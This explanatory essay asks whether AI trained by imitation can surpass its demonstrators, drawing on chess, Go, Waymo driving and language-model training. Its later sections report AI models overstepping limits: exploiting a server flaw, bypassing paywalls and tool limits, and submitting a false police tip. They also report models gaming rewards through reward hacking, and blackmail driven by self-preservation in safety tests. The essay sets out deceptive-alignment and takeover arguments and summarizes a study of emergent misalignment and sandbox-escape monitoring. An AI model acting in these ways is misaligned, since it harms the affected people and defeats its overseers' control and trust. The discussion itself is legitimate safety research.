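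To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how strongly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Accuracy fell as experts wrote more about subjects they did not understand.

Generalization, which required combining facts from different experts, was harder. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the president's spouse when one expert knew who the spouse was and another knew the spouse's occupation. A one-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut that guesses the most common answer of the right kind. Training on more varied wordings of the separate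 facts raised accuracy to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to 62 per cent, since each step was then a fact that some expert knew.

These experiments measure only recall of facts, and the experts' errors were random by design. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Is it only averaging?

Critics of the chess result say it shows only the long-known benefit of averaging many noisy judgements, under a grander name. They expect this benefit to be small and to disappear among strong experts, who make few random errors. Zhang and colleagues themselves say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

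The gain over weak players was substantial. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000, and 76 per cent against one rated 1300. But as the cap rose, the improvement over it fell from roughly 500 points to 200 and then to nothing, as the critics predict.

The research on judges is less clear. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to forecasting share prices. Models of judges beat the judges on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, though the margin of error for experts included zero. But Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise explained the difference, partly because the pattern reversed in business decisions and partly because it changed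 when they corrected for measurement errors.

Goldberg's figures also do not show the benefit of modelling shrinking as judges become more accurate. Modelling improved the correlations of his ten most accurate psychologists by an average of 0.03, and those of the ten least accurate by 0.015. But even the best psychologist reached only 0.39, so none was as strong an expert as a chess grandmaster. His data do show that modelling adds no benefit once the judgements are averaged. The combined judgement of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, and a model of it had 0.33.

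The objection therefore holds for denoising, which can only choose among answers that demonstrators already give fairly often, but not for selection. Even the best lawyer and the best doctor know little of each other's fields, so a model that draws on both can outperform each of them over the whole range of questions, though it may be no better than the lawyer on legal questions.

### Strong students of weak teachers

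A learner may also bring knowledge that its demonstrators lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

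gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would be right 90 per cent of the time when trained on correct labels, then a student that reaches 75 per cent with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks when its teacher was at roughly the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where GPT-4 recovered about 10 per cent of the gap.

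Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should imitate its teacher perfectly and gain nothing. The student outperforms its teacher because its imitation is incomplete. It has already learned much of what it needs in pre-training, and a limited number of labels may show it which task to perform without teaching it all of the teacher's errors. On the preference task, when the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some errors, but larger students copied fewer.

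Burns and colleagues therefore changed the loss to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The change helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in size.

Later theory supports the explanation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 units and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A perfect imitator never disagrees with its teacher, so the result guarantees it no improvement. The paper also warns against training the student too long on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents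 a practical method for learning when to trust the weak teacher.

These results are optimistic about human supervision for two reasons. The student models were trained on text written by people far more capable than the small models that supervised them, whereas a system with superhuman skills may have no examples of those skills to learn from. A future system may also represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easier to copy than the small models' errors were in 2023.

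Of the experiments that use only demonstrations or labels, this one comes closest to testing conduct, because some of the language tasks concerned ethics and people's preferences between chatbot answers partly reflect honesty and harm. The low recovery on preferences is discouraging, since developers use models of those preferences to decide which behaviour to reward. But recognizing a better answer is a skill, and Burns and colleagues did not test whether the student would behave better when it acted.

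### Ranked demonstrations and outside rewards

Demonstrations say more when someone also says which are better. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues trained a reward model on recordings ranked from worst to best, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The model gives each moment of a recording a reward and adds these up to a total, R. Training adjusts the rewards so that better recordings get higher totals, using the formula

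probability that B ranks above A = exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

A learner then practises to maximize this reward. If the better recordings of a running robot all cover more ground, the reward keeps rising with distance beyond the best recording, so the learner can go further than any demonstrator. With 12 ranked recordings for each game, the method beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The demonstrators were partially trained game-playing programs, not people.

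The ranking supplies information that the behaviour alone does not contain, but it can also mislead. If a racing driver's faster laps all pass closer to the barrier, the reward model may learn to reward closeness, and a learner that extends that trend will crash. The learner's conduct improves only if whoever ranks the demonstrations considers conduct and the demonstrations vary enough in it.

A learner that receives the real reward needs no ranking. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) let a learner watch an imperfect expert while practising the task itself for reward. At each point, a confidence measure determines whether the learner follows the expert or its own experience. Its scores were up to 130 per cent higher than those of a standard reinforcement learner without an expert. The expert speeds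 up learning, and the reward allows the learner to surpass the expert.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

A model that matches its demonstrators on familiar tasks may still do worse than they do when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared how well fine-tuning and reinforcement learning handle such changes. One task was a card game in which a player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, where directions changed from compass points to left and right. The table gives accuracy under the new rules on the text versions of both tasks, with both methods starting from the same model.

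| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Further imitation made the model worse at the changed task, while practice with a reward made it better. Chu and colleagues still had to fine-tune their model first, because without this it did not follow instructions well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

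*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, also from 2025, disputes the general conclusion. It attributes much of the failure to training prompts that always state the rules in the same words, so the model learns to ignore them. With varied prompts, fine-tuned models handled new rules in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Demonstrations that spelled out the reasoning also helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or surpassed reinforcement learning. The original figures therefore depend on the particular demonstrations used and don't establish a fixed limit on imitation. Both studies measure only skill, on puzzles and navigation tasks with clear right answers.

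### Search that stays close to human play

Game-playing programs can also improve on an imitator by looking ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues did this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). Their programs use search to find strong moves, with a KL penalty of strength λ for diverging from the base policy, a model of human play. As in reinforcement learning, this multiplies the probability that the human model gives each move by exp(value/λ).

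Suppose human players choose a safe move 70 per cent of the time and a sharp one 30 per cent, and search finds that the sharp move raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the program plays the sharp move 76 per cent of the time. If another move is as good as the sharp one but people play it only once in 100,000 games, the program still plays it less than once in 10,000.

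In chess and Go, adding search to an imitator made it stronger and also better at predicting human moves. This makes sense if strong players look ahead, because an imitator without search would miss that part of their play. In a version of Diplomacy without conversation between players, the imitator with search predicted human moves as well as the imitator alone and played much better. These comparisons show improvement over the imitator, which can be weaker than the expert humans it learned from.

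How accurately a program predicts human play is some evidence of how the program itself plays, which a chess rating or a test of recalled facts is not. Playing as people expect is useful in Diplomacy because players depend on one another's cooperation. But predictive accuracy is only indirect evidence about conduct, since people also betray their allies in Diplomacy, and a program that predicts them well will do the same.

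## Evidence from deployed systems that began with imitation

Deployed systems get far more use than any experiment covers, in situations nobody chose. Their successes and failures rarely have one identifiable cause, though, because none of today's leading systems is a pure imitator and companies change many parts of training at once, while a controlled experiment can change one at a time. Programs that play Go, Waymo's driverless cars and language models all began with records of human behaviour, and developers then optimized the resulting systems.

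### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a neural network that learned to predict the moves of human experts. That network then played against itself and learned to favor moves that led to wins. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. During a match, a search program used both networks to look ahead. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

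AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started from random moves and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. At each position in a game against itself, the program ran 1,600 simulations and turned them into a set of search probabilities, π, which usually favoured stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, p. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

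(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. The second term is the log loss from behaviour cloning. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates too, but its demonstrator is a copy of itself with time to search, and that demonstrator improves whenever the network does. Christiano's amplification has the same structure, with a human and AI assistants in place of the search.

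After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A DeepMind blog post, quoted in Scientific American, attributed the new program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But the two programs also differed in design. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead is expected to win 99.9 per cent of games, so the new design alone could explain the score.

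AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games, then lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. Starting from human data did not limit Master to human-level play. It may have made Master somewhat weaker, although the hand-designed features could also explain part of the gap.

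DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only to predict expert moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it played better too. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Go is a special case because the rules score every finished game exactly. No move can harm anyone, so a program can safely practise millions of times. The score leaves out nothing that matters, so a program cannot raise it by damaging something the designers forgot to include. Very little went wrong. The oddest result Silver and colleagues report is that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

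### Adding a reward to imitated driving

Driving has no scoring rule as exact as the rules of Go, so Waymo's researchers tried using imitation to teach most of the driving and a simple reward to cover safety. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's existing planners was to crash or nearly crash in them.

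Their policy maximized its total reward plus λ times the log probability it gave to the recorded drivers' actions. The reward consisted only of penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, so the policy had to learn from the recordings to follow lanes, obey traffic lights and drive toward a destination. The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments. A failure is a segment with any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the recorded driver.

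| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than adversarial imitation, the better of the two imitation methods. Over the full test set it did slightly worse, though the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. The car also travelled less far under the combined method, so some of the gain may come from caution. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress made the car travel further without much loss of safety.

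Adversarial imitation, which had no safety reward, failed about a quarter less often than cloning in the hardest segments. Practice in a simulator therefore explains part of the combined method's improvement over cloning. Training a cloned policy on only the hardest 1 per cent of segments made it worse, with failures in 7.66 per cent of hard cases, because it had too few examples to learn ordinary driving. The same change raised the combined method's failure rate less, to 3.61 per cent.

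Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of adversarial imitation by type. The combined method's failures included 8 sideswipes and 2 departures from the road, compared with 16 and 8 for imitation. But 7 came from straying into a wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for imitation. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the reward, which penalized closeness and ignored lanes. In another 15 of the combined method's failures, a different vehicle hit the car, compared with 6 for imitation. Some of these collisions may be artefacts, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not brake to avoid the car.

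### Waymo on public roads

Waymo has since changed its methods. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model trained in simulation with rewards and penalties. A second model, the critic, flags poor driving in records of the fleet's own trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the driving model to learn from. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its own cars have now driven far more miles than those recordings cover. The driving model therefore often learns from corrected versions of the system's own behaviour, as AlphaGo Zero did, but with a learned critic in place of the rules of the game.

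Simulated traffic now reacts to the car, which addresses the main weakness of the 2022 experiment. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares driving in a replayed recording to stepping into a video, since the other vehicles don't respond. For rare events, Waymo (2026) has built a generative model that produces the camera and lidar images a car would receive if, for example, another vehicle drove towards it the wrong way. A vision-language model helps interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, though it is too slow to steer the car. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. Neither of Waymo's accounts reports how much any of these parts contributes.

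The combined result is fewer crashes than with human drivers. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 841 (82 per cent) fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* reports that an independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer.

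The figures compare Waymo's cars with motorists in general, some of whom are drunk or exhausted. The people whose driving Waymo recorded were presumably neither, so an exact copy of them might also crash less than the average motorist. The figures therefore show that the cars are much safer than the average motorist, but not that optimization made them safer than the drivers they learned from.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying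 to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept driving on city streets. The company says there were no injuries or collisions, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few freeway closures, and every closure has its own arrangement of cones and trucks. This could explain why the problem reached the road in the first place. It is a weaker explanation for November, because similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, and the engineers had a simulator that could generate many versions of the situation. Perhaps the fix did not work on new layouts, or the simulated closures lacked something that real ones have. The fault may also lie in how the cars detect closures rather than in how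 they choose actions, in which case neither imitation nor the reward is the cause.

Such a fault is worse when cars share one driving system. If one person misreads the cones, the next driver will probably read them correctly, but here three cars went into the same closure. A good average can also hide the fault, since ten more injury crashes in work zones would have changed the 82 per cent reduction only to 81. People drive into work zones too, and without their rate per mile we can't tell whether the cars were worse than human drivers in this respect.

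### How developers train language models now

Verma distinguishes three kinds of training that a current language model usually goes through after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer. Preference tuning teaches taste, using a learned model of which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards scores answers with a program, such as a unit test that runs the model's code.

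Companies seldom publish how much each training stage adds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an exception. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to a pre-trained model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But R1-Zero also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read, much as Waymo's reward-only driver swerved more and accelerated abruptly. Neither reward covered the human conventions that the system lost. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning.

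R1-Zero's training began with a model that had already imitated trillions of tokens of text, so despite its name it is not quite comparable to AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. The gain from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent measures what optimization adds to imitation, not what optimization could do alone.

### Proofs that nobody had demonstrated

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, found using the company's model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four days after the release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines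 how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected 2.

No human had demonstrated either proof, so these systems' skill is not limited to what people have already done. Alpöge did guide the approach to the first proof until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A batch of papers OpenAI released in October is better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the model solved or made progress on 372. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

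It is harder to say which stage of training deserves the credit. Verma, who worked with much smaller models, holds that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities without expanding them. Even if so, imitation need not be a ceiling, because sharpening can amount to a new ability over a long argument. An imitator that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 1,000-step proof in about one attempt out of 23,000. If reinforcement learning raises that figure to 99.9 per cent, the model succeeds in more than one attempt out of three. Pre-training would still have supplied the definitions and techniques, and perhaps every individual kind of step.

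Formal mathematics shares Go's advantage of a reliable score, since Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. But this score doesn't measure understanding. Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. Someone reading 1,000 lines a day would need 46 years to read the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but two and a half months to read the 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

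### Human habits and products of optimization

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In the case that drew the most attention, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

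People do most of these things too. Many office workers have bypassed a paywall or a web filter, and instructions are easy to find online, so the model could easily have learned the methods by imitation. The circumstances in which it used them look more like a result of optimization, because three of the four kinds of action removed an obstacle to finishing a task, and rewarding finished tasks favours such actions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic likewise reported in a risk update that its model Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, though it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. The false tip is harder to attribute to either imitation or optimization. The model that submitted it may have treated a real form as part of an exercise, which people don't commonly do and which isn't an obvious way to earn reward.

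A failure can also come from both imitation and reinforcement learning. Suppose people who meet a blocked page get around the block 2 per cent of the time and otherwise stop, and an imitator learns to do the same. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for stopping. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the fully optimized model gets around the block 75 per cent of the time. It learned the method from people, but does it more often because of the reward. A developer could test for this by giving the model the same blocked tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

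Anthropic has also attributed Claude's attempts to blackmail people in safety tests mainly to imitation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do this. If Anthropic is right, Claude imitated the machines in people's stories rather than the people who wrote them. A floor based on human behavior doesn't protect against this, because the training text also contains characters who behave far worse than their authors.

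Reward hacking, which means earning a score by unintended means, is at the other extreme. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. No demonstrator had taught the model to do this, since the reward was a formula that existed only in training. Developers now test for such behaviour before release. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes evaluations of reward hacking, one of which uses programming tasks that have no honest solution, so any passing result must come from cheating.

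The best evidence on how the two causes interact comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Anthropic's researchers gave a pre-trained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments used in Claude's development. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, none of which it had been taught (IBTimes UK, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour did not appear, which matches the earlier results on inoculation prompting. Optimization produced the cheating, but whether other misbehaviour followed depended on what cheating implied about the kind of author the model was imitating.

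Some safeguards work regardless of where a behaviour came from, such as Waymo's onboard layer, which rejects dangerous paths. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations run in its sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking out to reach off-limits outside systems. It did find models exploiting mistakes in how people had configured the sandbox.

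## Arguments about whether highly capable imitators would be safe

Nobody has built a pure imitator of people that is far more capable than today's systems, so the debate about whether one would be safe relies on argument. Much of the debate is about whether a powerful predictor trained only to copy people could contain something that pursues its own goals.

### What no human has ever done

Cohen and Hutter published their defence of imitation in AI Magazine in November 2025. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, but training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter therefore ask anyone who predicts a catastrophe to show that every step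 of their scenario is plausible.

Like the earlier bound on events that demonstrators never cause, this argument is weaker in situations that nobody recorded.

Cohen's theorem about reinforcement learning implies that a careful predictor must give some probability to a sudden switch to inhuman behaviour in new situations. This need not contradict the argument, because the guaranteed probability is only about one in 10^30 in the example of a 100-bit instruction. Reinforcement learning can find such unlikely behaviour and make it more likely, but a system that only samples from its predictions would almost never produce it, provided the true probability is close to that figure.

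In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, Cohen suggested training a model to imitate a group of people in a house with a computer. Researchers would show the group images, videos and audio, and record what they typed in response. Many copies of the model could then work much faster than people, and perhaps help to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

One commenter doubted that safe imitators would be developed in time. The commenter argued that they would have to copy human values accurately and would waste effort copying irrelevant quirks, while a dangerous optimizer could model only what served its goal. Cohen agreed that reinforcement learning needs far less data than imitation for a task like chess, but said that taking over the world is different because a system would need a good model of how people reason strategically and how to fool them.

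### People have never had that much power

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not with their reasoning. The reader suggested that no one has taken over the world may be because no one could, rather than because no one wanted to. If so, there is "zero data" on what people would do with that much power, and a faithful copy of someone who would become a tyrant with it would become one too.

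Another commenter replied that most people lose interest in wealth beyond a certain point and gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would share both traits. One of the two thought very few people would take $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's resources, without the consent of others, while the other would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent would. The share matters because developers can run many copies. If it is 10 per cent and each of 1,000 copies imitates a different random person, about 100 of them would take the money if they could. Imitating one carefully chosen person would avoid the risk of choosing people at random, but nobody has tested how that person would act with so much power.

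The objection weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator would not seize control. It does much less to weaken their argument that an imitator would not let humanity die out, since almost anyone would lose family and friends if that happened.

The forum reader thought imitators were probably safe for a different reason, which was that they would not become very powerful, but warned against relying on weakness in the long run. Imitators can also face unusual circumstances without having political power. For example, no demonstrator has experienced the situation of a copy that thinks 100 times faster than its demonstrator and runs alongside a million others.

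### Six stories about how imitation could go wrong

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause extinction. They restate each argument as numbered steps, and some of the restatements differ from the originals in important ways.

The oldest argument comes from *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky argues that an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, would still need goals because it has to decide how to think, what information to acquire and how to improve its own code. Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. In their version, a very good predictor might contain a planner that decides where to direct attention, and the planner might try to take over the world to make the predictions more accurate.

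They reply that the planner has only ever seen its choices affect one calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A model in which its choices matter only inside that calculation explains everything it has seen. A model in which they also affect the Earth is much more complicated and predicts no better, so the planner has no reason to look for ways to affect anything outside the calculation. This is a good reply for an imitator trained by an external optimizer, but it is weaker for the kind of system Yudkowsky originally had in mind, which rewrites itself.

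Christiano's 2016 argument, which he considers only possibly correct, is that one explanation a predictor considers for its data is a broadcast of human behaviour by intelligent beings elsewhere. These beings would copy human behaviour in the hope that some predictor will come to rely on the broadcast, then change it at a well-chosen moment, and the predictor would repeat the change. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick human behaviour from among all the worlds worth influencing, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from one of those worlds. Nobody can settle this dispute by calculating which explanation is simpler.

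A third argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one would describe a takeover without a working plan. But this reply covers only harms that human authors could not plan themselves. Human authors do know how to write a blackmail letter, and Anthropic attributes Claude's attempts at blackmail in tests to stories about evil AI.

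### Is perfect planning easier to learn than human planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), AI researcher David Krueger argues that because people plan, a model that imitates their decisions well should learn something like their planning. The model probably won't learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a model could have dangerous intermediate goals, such as acquiring power.

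Cohen and Hutter's version begins with the claim that achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. The original post does not say this, though Krueger said in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* that superhuman planning is presumably simpler. The post is also more tentative than Cohen and Hutter's version, allowing that mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that developers could restrict the model to prevent planning.

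The reply is that the data rule out the simpler idea that people plan optimally. If optimal planning means taking over the world to ensure success, nobody in the data planned optimally. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner.

Data can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose the unlimited planner starts out a million times more probable because its description is 20 bits shorter, but people cut enough corners that the human-like planner gives each recorded action twice the probability that the unlimited planner does. After 20 actions the two planners are about equally probable, and after 40 the human-like planner is a million times more probable.

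Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network learning in sudden insights, where it would learn to plan in general before it learned human limits, and would be dangerous in between. His concern therefore applies mainly to a partly trained model. During ordinary training, such a model only predicts recorded actions and its choices don't affect the world, so the danger would arise mainly if developers stopped training too early or let the model act while it was still learning.

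The reply has a gap too, because the calculation works only if the two planners act differently in the recorded situations. Records of people answering emails may provide little evidence about a limit that matters only when someone could acquire enormous power.

### A planner that predicts people who plan

Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 tweet that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning, the ability to do those things exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter cite this tweet but add a step that isn't in it, in which the planning part of the system discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then controls them.

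Some researchers accept that a highly capable imitator may contain a planning routine, but dispute that the routine would be dangerous. They argue that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If it works out how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, its output is still only a list of keystrokes, and no computer gets made until something types them. To predict a person, the imitator has to give the routine that person's goals and abilities, so it has no use for a plan to seize the world's resources for some other end.

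This answers the added step well if the model only predicts text. If developers connect its output to a real keyboard, the plans get carried out, but they are still the sort of plans the imitated person would make. Yudkowsky's own point still holds, and it matters after imitation because a model that has learned to plan can apply that skill to whatever goal later training gives it.

### A planner that pretends

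In the deceptive alignment argument, a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter say that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and that the paper claims only that deception could happen.

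In the adapted version, the network contains a planner with its own goal. The planner believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its answers during training change its parameters, and that its answers after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates people perfectly until training ends, so that training does not change its goal, and then tries to take control.

Cohen and Hutter first deny that the planner would form these beliefs. They argue that it only needs to understand the calculation it takes part in, and that nothing in its experience shows that anything continues after the next update. It also doesn't need a concept of itself, since existing planning programs work without one. This argument seems less convincing for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how developers train language models, although a model might never apply that information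 to itself.

Their other reply concerns the training process. Training rewards calculating what a human would do, so some part of the network must do it. During training, the planner only has to approve the result every time, and they remark that "a rock could do that". Its parameters would be more useful elsewhere in the network, such as in spotting exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them. The planner cannot prevent this, because it can only approve and can't control how its parameters change afterwards.

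The argument relies mostly on this reply, which depends on how the network is built. Suppose the planner affects the output only through a switch that is 99.9999 per cent on. Small changes to the planner's parameters then barely alter the output, and the training signal reaching it is about 250,000 times weaker than if the switch were half on, so the planner could survive for a long time. But many training methods shrink parameters that do nothing useful, which would slowly erode the planner. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, and that it gets more complicated when the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates people.

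They show that none of the six arguments establishes that imitation is likely to end in catastrophe. Their own case that catastrophe is unlikely still depends on good imitation in unfamiliar situations.

### Predicting a writer is harder than being one

Many of these arguments assume that a system trained on human text has a human-level task. Yudkowsky disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). His example is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 and 97, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict the number that comes next. A model that can't do this and guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100 has a log loss of 3.2 nats on the second number, while one that can has almost none.

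Ordinary text contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the writer learned from an experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate it. Someone may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model must predict word by word as it goes. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. An actress who knows exactly which errors you will make can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if models did it by thinking as humans do.

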